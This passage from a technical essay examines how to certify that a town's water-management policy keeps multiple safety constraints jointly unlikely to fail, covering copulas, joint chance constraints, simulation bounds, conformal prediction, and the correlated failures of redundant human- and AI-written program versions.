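Nasri and Rémillard (2023), in *Identifiability and inference for copula-based semiparametric models for random vectors*, are more relaxed about the choice of copula. They agree that nobody can interpret the copula's shape in this case, but the choice doesn't affect calculations about the same two events, since every copula that fits gives the same answer. If the chosen family has one parameter, as the Clayton does, the data can determine it. The Student t copula has two parameters, ρ and ν, and the data supply only one number, which can't determine both. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), on generating artificial gaps in data sets,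 likewise treats the copula as a convenient way to produce every possible pattern of gaps.

The choice of copula matters once the town asks about anything other than those two events. Suppose the town knows that both constraints fail together on 54 days in a million. A Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 and a Clayton copula with θ = 0.187 both fit that figure. If the town then tightens both limits to 1-in-a-million events, the Gaussian copula predicts 4.5 joint violations in a billion days and the Clayton about 30. With twenty constraints the ambiguity is far worse, because the full joint probability table still has more than a million free numbers after the certificates have fixed the single probabilities.

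### What recorded margins add

Recorded margins can distinguish these two copulas. The hospital and the school are both in their worst tenth of days on the same day about 12 times a year under the Gaussian copula and about 7 times under the Clayton. Over ten years that is 118 days compared with 73, a clear difference if the days are roughly independent. A joint violation, by contrast, would happen about once in 50 years under either copula.

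Fitting a copula to constraint margins uses near misses to learn about violations, which works only if both have the same causes. A power cut can push two comfortable margins below zero within minutes, with no near misses beforehand. Marshall-Olkin shocks, used in reliability models, describe that kind of failure better than a copula fitted to ordinary days. The margins also have to be the true values rather than readings from a shared biased sensor.

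The verifier could also simulate a million days in the world model and record all twenty margins, which would give plenty of data about the tails. A copula fitted to these data would describe the model's dependence, including the effects of any normal distributions that the builder used for convenience.

### Errors in series and parallel systems

Two papers from 2025 apply copulas to engineering failures. Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra (2025), in *Use of copula functions in error assessment*, derive the error from wrongly assuming independence. For a series system, which needs every component, let û₁ to ûₙ be the components' reliabilities. The relative error in the system's reliability is

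(Ĉ(û₁, …, ûₙ) − û₁ × … × ûₙ) / (û₁ × … × ûₙ)

where Ĉ is the survival copula of the lifetimes. For a parallel system, which fails only if all components do, let u₁ to uₙ be their failure probabilities. The relative error is then

(u₁ × … × uₙ − C(u₁, …, uₙ)) / (1 − u₁ × … × uₙ)

A positive value means that the assumption of independence makes the system look less reliable than it is.

The paper gives the direction of the error for eleven kinds of copula but no worked numbers. For the hospital and the school under the Clayton copula with θ = 1, the formulas give an error of +0.05 per cent for the series system and −0.05 per cent for the parallel one. Both errors look negligible because they are fractions of a reliability close to 1, but they are much larger as fractions of the failure probability. Assuming independence gives a probability of at least one violation of 0.2 per cent instead of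 0.15 per cent, which is a third too high. It gives a probability of both violations of 1 in a million instead of 500 in a million, which is one 500th of the correct value.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues find these directions for the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula with a positive parameter. That family can represent only weak dependence, and at p = 0.001 it can at most double the joint probability. Their summary table lists the opposite directions for the Clayton copula, which can't be right for positive θ because the joint failure probability is then always above the product of the individual failure probabilities.

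### Five copulas for a connected car

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, study a driver-assistance system that can suffer a random hardware fault or a successful cyberattack. They calculate the probability that both happen within 200 hours, and vary the copula. In their simulation of a new system, where early faults are common, the fault has a probability of 0.0587 and the attack 0.441:

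| Copula | Probability of both |
|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0259 |
| Frank, θ = 2.5 | 0.0418 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.65 | 0.0543 |
| Clayton, θ = 1 | 0.0546 |
| Gumbel, θ = 3 | 0.0573 |
| Highest possible | 0.0587 |

The Frank copula has no tail dependence, and the Gumbel copula has it only in the upper tail. With ρ = −0.65, the Gaussian copula gives 0.0020, less than a tenth of the value under independence.

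The almost equal Gaussian and Clayton results don't show that the choice of family is unimportant. The parameters give different rank correlations, 0.45 for the Gaussian copula and 0.33 for the Clayton. More importantly, the attack succeeds 44 per cent of the time, so even the strongest possible dependence can raise the joint probability by only a factor of 2.3. For two violations with a probability of 0.001 each, dependence could raise it by a factor of up to 1,000.

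The results for the Student t copula are not comparable with the others. Li and colleagues found that their calculation became unstable when both failure probabilities were close to zero, so in those runs they started the fault probability at 0.1. They report a joint probability of 0.133 for ρ = 0.65, more than twice the maximum in the table. Such instability would be a serious drawback for safety certificates, where every probability is low.

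The study also varies when the manufacturer releases a security patch. With the Gaussian copula, releasing the patch after 48 hours instead of 24 roughly doubles the joint probability. This comparison depends less on the copula than the absolute figures do, because if the hardware risk stays the same, an earlier patch can't raise the joint probability under any copula.

Li and colleagues state that no data set records cyberattacks and hardware faults occurring together in one component. They fitted the rate of attacks to data from a hacking competition, but chose the dependence parameters themselves. The table therefore shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, not how often real cars suffer both failures.

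### Fitting a copula or relying on bounds

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, argues for using copulas on AI systems despite the missing data. He breaks a workflow into stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. He gives each stage its own loss distribution, joins the distributions with a copula, and estimates the total loss by simulation. Where an AI component has no failure history, he borrows a "lookalike" distribution from a similar machine or process and updates it as data arrive.

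Choosing a copula makes the analyst state the assumption about dependence, lets them change it and see what happens, and gives a usable number instead of a wide range. Multiplying the separate probabilities is also a choice of copula, just as it is a choice of beta factor, and it is usually a worse one.

Sceptics doubt that a convenient formula can replace knowledge of the causes. Larsson and Geenens both mention the statistician Thomas Mikosch, who objected to the whole approach and asked why anyone should convert quantities to uniform ranks. Defenders answer that the conversion is only for convenience, but this doesn't help someone who has to choose a copula family for events that have never happened together. For safety certificates, sceptics would use only bounds that hold for every copula, such as the union bound or the limit of 0.4 per cent for five or more violations.

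A sensitivity test over several copula families cannot replace such a bound. In the table for twenty constraints, the Clayton copula gives the highest probability of five or more violations, 0.15 per cent, and changing θ does not raise it noticeably. But four pumping stations that each serve five stakeholders can produce a probability of 0.4 per cent. An analyst who reported the highest figure in the table would underestimate this by more than half, because each copula there has only one hidden factor.

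Partial knowledge can also give a bound without a choice of copula family, as in the earlier count of violated pairs. If the town can show that no pair fails together on more than 54 in a million days, then five or more violations occur on at most 190 × 0.000054 / 10, or 0.10 per cent, of days under any copula. At 2 in a million per pair, the bound is 0.004 per cent. If pairs fail together as often as under the Clayton copula, the bound is 0.95 per cent, which is weaker than the 0.4 per cent bound that the town already has.

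If the town can accept five or more violations on 0.5 per cent of days, the general bound is enough and the copula doesn't matter. If the target is 0.1 per cent, the policy would pass under the Gaussian copula and fail under the Clayton. A fitted copula can then help the engineers decide which margins to record and which shared causes to look for, but I wouldn't base the certificate on it. Without better evidence about the tails, the town would have to tighten the twenty certificates to 0.00025, as the general bound requires.

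## Verifying several constraints together

The town can avoid both the general bound and the choice of a copula if the verifier uses the world model to estimate or bound the probability of any violation, or of five or more, instead of certifying twenty probabilities separately. The policy then no longer has to be safe under the worst dependence that twenty separate certificates would allow.

### The worst margin and the fifth-worst

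Let g₁ to g₂₀ be the safety margins of the twenty constraints on one day, so that the policy violates constraint i when gᵢ is below zero. In optimisation, a limit on the probability of one violation is an *individual chance constraint*. A *joint chance constraint* sets one limit for the whole list:

P(g₁ ≥ 0 and … and g₂₀ ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

All twenty margins are at or above zero exactly when the smallest one is. If M is the smallest margin, the joint constraint is therefore the same as P(M ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, which limits a single quantity. Geng and Xie give this equivalence for constraints in general, and it is exact, unlike the union bound. The margins can be in different units, such as bar for the hospital and milligrams of chlorine per litre for the clinic, because only their signs matter.

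Geng and Xie warn that taking the worst margin can destroy structure that made the separate constraints easy to handle. If one margin is normally distributed, a short formula gives the probability that it falls below zero. But the smallest of twenty normal margins is generally not normally distributed, and no such formula exists for it.

To check for "five or more violations", the verifier can sort the day's margins from lowest to highest. The policy has violated at least five constraints exactly when the fifth-lowest margin is below zero, so the town can limit the probability that this margin is negative. *Event Constrained Programming* (Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues, 2025) allows any logical combination of constraints, including "at least" and "at most" a given number. The method gives each constraint a yes-or-no variable in every simulated scenario and applies the logic to those variables.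 The town could use this to require that the hospital's constraint holds and that at most four of the others fail.

### One run for all twenty constraints

These definitions work only if the verifier evaluates all twenty constraints on the same simulated day. In each run, it has to draw one candidate world model, one pressure sensor condition, and one set of storms and demands, and use them for every constraint.

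Suppose the hospital and the school lose pressure only during a power cut, which has a probability of 0.001 and always affects both. In a million runs that simulate both buildings, both constraints fail in about 1,000. Now suppose an engineer simulates the hospital a million times, then the school a million times with new random numbers, and pairs the results run by run. Both constraints fail in only about one pair. The separate violation rates are correct either way, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

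### Counting bad days

*Monte Carlo simulation* needs a fixed policy, a world model that can generate independent days, and a definition of the bad event. It gives an upper bound on the event's probability at a chosen confidence level. It requires no assumption about how the constraint violations depend on each other, because each simulated run already includes that dependence.

If the event has probability p, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95 per cent upper bound after N runs without the event is the value of p that makes this 0.05:

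p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show that five or more violations happen on at most 1 day in 10,000, the town needs about 30,000 runs without such a day. To pass with one such day, it needs about 47,000 runs, and with two, about 63,000. A limit of one in a million takes 3 million clean runs. Confirming the figure for independent violations, 1.5 in 100 billion, would take 200 billion clean runs.

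Days with fewer than five violations don't count against the policy in this test. If each constraint fails with probability 0.001, the 30,000 runs will contain about 600 violations, and the policy still passes if no day has five or more. To reach the same limit through the general bound, the town would need to certify that each of the twenty constraints fails with probability at most 0.000025. Showing this by simulation would take at least 120,000 runs with no violations.

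A safe policy can still fail verification by chance. If the true probability of five or more violations in a run is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, there is a 22 per cent chance that none of 30,000 runs has that many. If the true probability is 1 in a million, the chance is 97 per cent.

Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025) report in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* that an aircraft wing designed using only 50 scenarios had no failures in 10,000 simulated scenarios. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on its failure probability.

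### Choosing a policy from scenarios

Monte Carlo simulation tests a finished policy, whereas *scenario optimisation* uses one set of data both to choose a policy and to bound its risk. Its inputs are N independent simulated or recorded days, a cost to minimise, and d adjustable numbers, such as the target pressure in each of ten periods of the day. The method finds the settings that minimise this cost while keeping the worst margin at or above zero on all N days.

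Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the main theorem in 2008. It assumes that the problem is convex, which means roughly that, on any given day, a mixture of two acceptable settings is also acceptable. The probability that the chosen settings have a violation probability above ε is then at most

C(N, 0)(1 − ε)ᴺ + C(N, 1) ε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … + C(N, d − 1) εᵈ⁻¹(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ⁺¹

With one adjustable number, only the first term remains, and the town again needs about 30,000 days for a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. With ten, it needs about 157,000. A simpler rule is sufficient but asks for more data:

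N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With δ = 0.05 and d = 10, it gives about 260,000 days.

Neither formula depends on the number of constraints, because each day is tested only on its worst margin. Verifying twenty constraints therefore requires as many days as verifying two.

The theorem covers the event that at least one constraint is violated, but generally not the event that five or more are violated together. One setting may violate four constraints and another a different four, while a weighted average of the two violates all eight, so the problem is no longer convex. The theorem also doesn't apply to a neural network, which is not convex in its parameters and may have millions of them. Crespo and colleagues use later versions of scenario theory that don't require convex constraints.

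If some simulated days include a power cut that no policy can handle, no setting passes on every day, and the engineer has to leave some days out, which weakens the guarantee. Crespo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem with two requirements, in which an optimiser looks for a small region that encloses 500 data points. The region that enclosed all 500 missed 1.6 per cent of 20,000 new points. When the optimiser could leave out 25 points, or 5 per cent, the region's area shrank from 78 to 22, but the region missed 8.8 per cent of new points. The share left out underestimated the risk because the optimiser had left out the points that would have enlarged the region most.

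### Bounding the largest prediction error

*Conformal prediction* can work without a trusted simulator. It uses past prediction errors to limit the next one. The town needs a model that predicts the twenty margins for a day, and n calibration days on which it also measured the true margins. It also has to choose a scale σᵢ for each constraint beforehand, such as the typical size of the error in that margin. The score of a calibration day is its largest scaled error:

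S = the largest value of (predicted gᵢ − actual gᵢ)/σᵢ over the twenty constraints

The engineer sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as q. With probability at least 1 − α, all twenty margins on a new day will be at least their predicted value minus qσᵢ. This assumes only that the new day is *exchangeable* with the calibration days, which means every ordering of the days is equally likely, so the new day's score is equally likely to have any rank.

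Suppose the policy acts only when all twenty of these lower limits are at or above zero, and otherwise calls an operator. The probability that it both acts and violates a constraint is then at most α. If the policy rarely acts, the violation rate on the days it does act may be higher than α.

For α = 1 in 10,000, the town needs at least 9,999 calibration days. With that many, q is the largest score on any of them, and with fewer, the method gives no finite limit. Separate limits for the twenty constraints, each with a twentieth of the risk, would need 199,999 days. The 9,999 is lower than the 30,000 for simulation because the conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the town might have drawn, not with 95 per cent confidence for the set it has. For "five or more violations", the engineer can use the fifth-largest scaled error instead of the largest.

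Collecting 9,999 real calibration days takes 27 years. A summer of 99 days is enough for a limit of 1 per cent, but winter days are not exchangeable with summer days. Days under a new policy are also not exchangeable with days under the old one, because the policy affects both the margins and the errors.

### How much splitting the budget gives up

Hou and Roald (2020), in *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow*, measured how separate and joint limits compare on a standard test grid with 24 nodes, where supply and demand vary randomly at two of them. Their method keeps every generator and power line a certain number of standard deviations away from its limit. It tests the resulting schedule on 10,000 samples and adjusts that number until the violation rate matches the target. The target applies either to the limit that is violated most often or to the event that any limit is violated.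 These are the averages of 20 repetitions with normally distributed disturbances, checked on 100,000 new samples:

| Target | Most-violated limit | Any limit violated | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each limit | 9.8% | 29.5% | 42,202 |
| 5% for each limit | 4.8% | 15.8% | 42,376 |
| 1% for each limit | 0.95% | 3.4% | 42,709 |
| 10% for any violation | 3.0% | 10.0% | 42,486 |
| 5% for any violation | 1.4% | 5.0% | 42,633 |
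| 1% for any violation | 0.27% | 1.0% | 42,919 |

When each limit had its own 1 per cent violation target, the schedule violated at least one limit 3.4 per cent of the time. Reducing that rate to 1 per cent raised the cost by 0.5 per cent.

Hou and Roald call budget splitting too conservative but don't test it. A rough calculation shows how much stricter it would be. Their formulation has 48 generator limits, two for each of the 24 nodes, plus two limits for each line. Splitting 1 per cent equally among the generator limits alone would allow each a violation probability of about 0.02 per cent, about one-thirteenth of the 0.27 per cent that the jointly tuned schedule needed. If disturbances are normally distributed, the safety margins would have to be about a quarter wider. Much of that extra margin would be unnecessary, because all the generators respond to the same total imbalance and so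 move together.

Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, show how much of the allowed risk can go unused when a planner limits the sum of collision probabilities. In their simulation, an automated lorry approaches a crossing at the same time as a human driver, who may brake or keep going. The planning horizon is seven steps. One version of the planner allows at most a 5 per cent probability of the vehicles coming too close at each step. Another, which they call joint, limits the sum of those probabilities over all steps to 5 per cent, so it itself uses the union bound.

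In 10,000 simulated crossings, vehicles came too close in 1.72 per cent of runs with the sum and 4.94 per cent with separate limits. The version with the sum used its whole budget, averaging 0.0499 violated steps per run. Runs with a violation averaged about 2.9 violated steps because vehicles that are too close at one step are usually still too close at the next, and the sum counted every such step. Planning cost was 11 per cent higher with the sum than with separate limits. The separate limits alone would allow vehicles to come too close in up to 35 per cent of runs, and the measured rate was lower only because the violations overlapped so much. The study therefore measures how conservative the sum is, but does not test a method that controls the joint probability directly.

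The 2026 paper *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, by Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, includes a method that generates 1,000 candidate solutions with different safety margins, checks all the constraints of each candidate together on a million new scenarios, and keeps the best candidate that passes. The test problems were choosing items for a knapsack, matching pairs and finding a short route. Each had 3 to 10 constraints that had to hold simultaneously at least 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the time. The same random disturbances affected every constraint, so violations could have common causes.

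For comparison, Dumouchelle and colleagues split the risk budget and used a formula that is exact for each constraint alone when disturbances are normally distributed, so any loss comes from the split. Averaged over 20 instances of each problem, the results fell short of the best known value by 1.6 to 7.5 per cent. With a more cautious formula for each constraint, the shortfall was 0.9 to 10.4 per cent. The certified joint method fell short by at most 0.64 per cent and met the joint requirement in every instance.

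In all nine combinations of problem and size, the exact split lost less at a 1 per cent limit than at a 10 per cent limit. One likely reason is the shape of the normal distribution. With ten constraints, splitting a 10 per cent limit widens each constraint's margin by 1.04 standard deviations, while splitting a 1 per cent limit widens it by 0.76. None of the three studies tested a limit below 1 per cent, so they don't show how much the town would lose by splitting a limit of 1 in 10,000. If a single power cut can break many constraints at once, the loss may not shrink in the same way as the limit is lowered.

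The certificate in the 2026 paper is also too coarse for such rare events. To allow for sampling error and the choice among 1,000 candidates, it requires a success rate 0.22 percentage points above the target, which would exceed 100 per cent for a target of 99.99 per cent. The town could instead look for a policy with no bad days in the test runs. If it tests 1,000 policies on the same runs and picks one with no bad days, it needs about 99,000 runs rather than 30,000, because testing more policies makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by luck.

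### What a joint guarantee costs

Geng and Xie cite proofs that finding the best policy under a joint chance constraint is strongly NP-hard in general, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In tests by Dumouchelle and colleagues, the joint method was slower than the exact split on the smallest knapsack problems (88 seconds compared with 0.1) but faster on the largest matching problems (565 seconds compared with 761).

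Simulation gives only statistical confidence. To compute a sound bound, a verifier has to track which constraints the policy has already violated during the day. For one constraint, this at most doubles the number of states in the model. For "five or more of twenty", it can multiply the number of states by 6,197, because there are 6,196 possible sets of four or fewer violated constraints, and one more state covers five or more.

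A joint guarantee can also give each stakeholder less assurance. If the probability of any violation is at most 1 in 10,000, so is the probability of violating each constraint. But a limit on the probability of five or more violations doesn't limit the probability of violating a particular constraint, so the policy could break the angling club's constraint every day. An optimiser will do that if it saves money. The town can prevent this by keeping a separate limit for each constraint alongside the joint one.

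The engineer can get both kinds of figure from the simulated runs by counting the violations of each constraint and the days with five or more violations. If a constraint has no violations in N runs, the upper bound on its violation probability is about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence when it is considered alone, but about 6/N if all twenty bounds must hold together at that confidence.

The loss of independence between stakeholders is harder to repair. To check a joint certificate, the angling club needs the definitions of all twenty constraints, not just its own. If the hospital changes its minimum pressure, the joint certificate is out of date for everyone. The verifier can recount without new simulations if it saved the margins from every run and the policy hasn't changed.

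### Dependence missing from the runs

A joint guarantee accounts only for the dependence that its model or data contain. If the simulator has no variable for the pressure sensor's health, a billion runs without a violation provide no evidence about days when the sensor is biased. The town still has to allow for such causes separately.

Crespo and colleagues point out that designs can be very sensitive to the assumed distribution, and that data may not be enough to show how some quantities depend on each other. Suppose the town measured chlorine at the clinic in one year and the flow of the river in another. No analysis of those records can show whether the two go wrong on the same days. A simulator will still produce a joint probability, but whoever built it had to assume how the two are related.

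The same problem arises when a model learns other people's behaviour. Börve and colleagues used the correct probabilities for the driver at the crossing. In a second test, a lane change in dense traffic, they estimated those probabilities from 100 simulated drives. They state that the guarantee no longer holds with such a learned component. No controller had a collision in its 100 test runs, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 per cent.

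Real records can include causes that nobody thought to model, but only if those causes occurred while someone was recording. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any given day, independently of other days, a year of daily records has less than a 4 per cent chance of including it.

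## Whether a second model or sensor fails independently

A fault that the world model leaves out won't appear in simulated runs, however many are done. The usual remedy is a second check, such as another sensor or a world model built by another team. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that if two redundant parts fail independently, each at a rate of 1/n, they fail together at a rate of only 1/n². Suppose the town's two models each wrongly approve a dangerous plan on 1 day in 1,000. If these mistakes are independent, both models approve a dangerous plan on only 1 day in a million.

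Independent failure is often plausible for parts that wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts that independent wear can make redundant hardware much more reliable, but adds that this doesn't directly carry over to software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Two programs therefore fail together whenever they receive an input that both handle wrongly. The same is true of two world models with fixed errors, so the town needs to know how much the inputs that one model gets wrong overlap with those the other gets wrong.

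### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program received simulated radar echoes, produced 240 intermediate yes-or-no results, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor. An error in any of these outputs counted as a failure. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

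Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 inputs, a tenth of the actual number.

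In the preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared occurred in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One student's program failed 231 times because of this mistake and another's failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But a shared mistake doesn't always produce shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers after rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but more than one of the programs failed on the same input only eight times.

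The experiment covered one small task, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the study. Knight and Leveson rejected some of the critics' claims as inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that teams can work in isolation and still produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Of all the programs that teams might write for a specification, let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. A randomly chosen program fails on x with probability θ(x). If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)².

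The inputs also vary. Averaged over them, one program fails with probability p = E[θ], and two fail together with probability

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

This follows from the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur). The extra term is the same covariance that doubt about the old main created between the town's constraints, with difficult inputs in place of unfavourable candidate models.

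Suppose 1 per cent of days are difficult, and each model misses a danger on a tenth of those days and on no others. Each model then fails on 1 day in 1,000. If their misses are independent within the difficult days, both fail on 1 day in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were independent across all days.

We can estimate the variance from the 1986 results. The average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, so p² is about 0.5 in a million. A random pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. Nearly all joint failures therefore come from the variance term, although the standard deviation of the difficulty is only about 0.35 per cent. A low failure rate is not evidence of independence, because a small variance can be much larger than p².

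Eckhardt and Lee gave a hypothetical example in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure probability is 0.0002. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five versions would bring it below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that level takes seventeen versions.

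Adding programs to a majority vote can make the system worse. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some group of inputs, a vote among more programs is more likely to be wrong on those inputs. If every other input is easy, a single program is safer on average than any majority vote.

These results are averages over the pairs that teams might produce, so a particular pair may never fail on the same input even if the average pair often does.

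### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input may then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the same derivation gives

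P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Littlewood and Miller point out that two versions can, in theory, do better than independent ones, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative.

For example, a simulator based on the physics of pipe flow might do badly on the 1 per cent of days when demand is unusual, and a model trained on past records might do badly on a different 1 per cent, when crews have closed valves for repairs. If each misses a danger with probability 0.1 on its own bad days and never on others, each fails with probability 0.001, but they never fail together. If both do badly on the same days, the probability that they fail together is again 1 in 10,000.

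A pair of versions made by different methods, A and B, fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. But a mixed pair can fail together more often than two versions made by the better method. Suppose two A versions fail together on 1 input in 100,000 and two B versions on 1 in 1,000. If a B version is ten times as likely as an A version to fail on each input, a mixed pair fails together on 1 in 10,000.

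Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to distribute the methods among the versions when a system works as long as any one version does. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule that holds without conditions nobody can check in practice.

Testing can also make the two models more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If the town corrects both models against the same ten years of records, the remaining errors are likely to be ones those records don't reveal, and both models may contain them.

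### What a correlated second version is still worth

Two versions can fail together far more often than independence predicts and still be much safer than one. In the 1986 experiment, an average program failed on 702 inputs in a million, while both programs in an average pair failed on 13. A system that stops safely whenever two programs disagree would therefore have cut undetected failures by a factor of about 54, compared with about 1,400 if the programs had failed independently.

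Such a system needs a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls compared the results of two programs and disconnected if they differed for too long, because the aircraft could fly and land without them. Swedish State Railways set signals to red when two programs disagreed. Similarly, the town can call an operator unless both models approve a plan. This causes more false alarms. If each model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of safe plans, operators will have to deal with up to 4 per cent of them.

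If a system has no safe way to stop, it needs three versions that vote. The 1986 counts imply that at least two out of three randomly chosen programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million. Voting removed 95 per cent of an average program's failures, compared with 99.8 per cent if failures were independent, so the remaining risk is about 25 times what it would be under independence. The 95 per cent reduction may be enough for a buyer who wants fewer breakdowns, but a certificate has to state the remaining risk.

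In their review, Littlewood and colleagues similarly found clear evidence that diverse versions make a system somewhat more reliable, but experts disagreed about how much. It was also hard to work out how reliable any particular system was, because that required measuring the dependence between its versions.

### Programs written by AI in 2026

AI systems can write many versions of a program cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification but had AI agents write the programs. The study combined five coding tools with 23 models, and each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

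In a million random tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

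Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. There were 419 inputs on which several Pascal programs failed, and the count was the same for Python and for Rust. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also evaluated all 17,296 possible groups of three. The next table compares their results with those of 1986, in failures per million tests. The figures for votes in 1986 and for independence are calculated from the published counts and average failure rates:

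| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 | 387 |
| Majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Majority of three if independent | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Voting cut the average number of failures to a third, and 68 per cent of the groups had no failures. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times, not much more than the average of 131 with voting. In the 1986 data, discarding the worst program leaves an average of 358 failures, still almost ten times the average with voting in that data.

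The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but it couldn't remove the circle mistake when two members of a group shared it.

Some of the other failures came from the specification, which was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. After rounding, the two interpretations gave different answers. Adding more versions doesn't protect against an error in the specification. If the town's specification defines the hospital's water pressure at the street instead of on the top floor, where it matters, both world models can predict the street pressure perfectly and still accept a plan that leaves the wards without water.

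Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They excluded programs that failed basic tests, then checked whether pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, they would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. On ordinary tests, about 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected.

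The average program passed every test for its problem 88 per cent of the time. Votes among three versions raised this to 90 per cent, and votes among five to 91 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the share of the possible gain that voting achieved, where 1 is the improvement that independent failures would bring and 0 is no improvement. The share was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. The source of the differences mattered for votes among three:

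| What the versions had in common | Share of the gain if it was the same | Share if it differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. However, no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS passed all the tests for 98 per cent of its problems, and the best mixed pair did so for 97 per cent. Adding a weaker model can reduce reliability more than the difference in its mistakes improves it.

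Different failures may also share a cause, so looking only at which tests failed can overstate the variety of mistakes. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most of them made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it.

### Different models under changed conditions

A second model is most valuable when conditions change, because the first is then most likely to be wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On their scale, where zero means independence, the average score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this increase comes from the number of tests, because the score grows with that number even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary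 tests and about 21 edge cases, and this difference alone would raise a score of 2.04 to about 3.0. Edge cases are also valid inputs under the original specification, so they do not test distribution shift.

The block-pushing tests by Maes and colleagues give more direct evidence. A new background colour raised the task failure rates of both LeWM and PLDM from 49.2 to 94 per cent. A new agent shape raised LeWM's failure rate to 74 per cent but left PLDM's almost unchanged.

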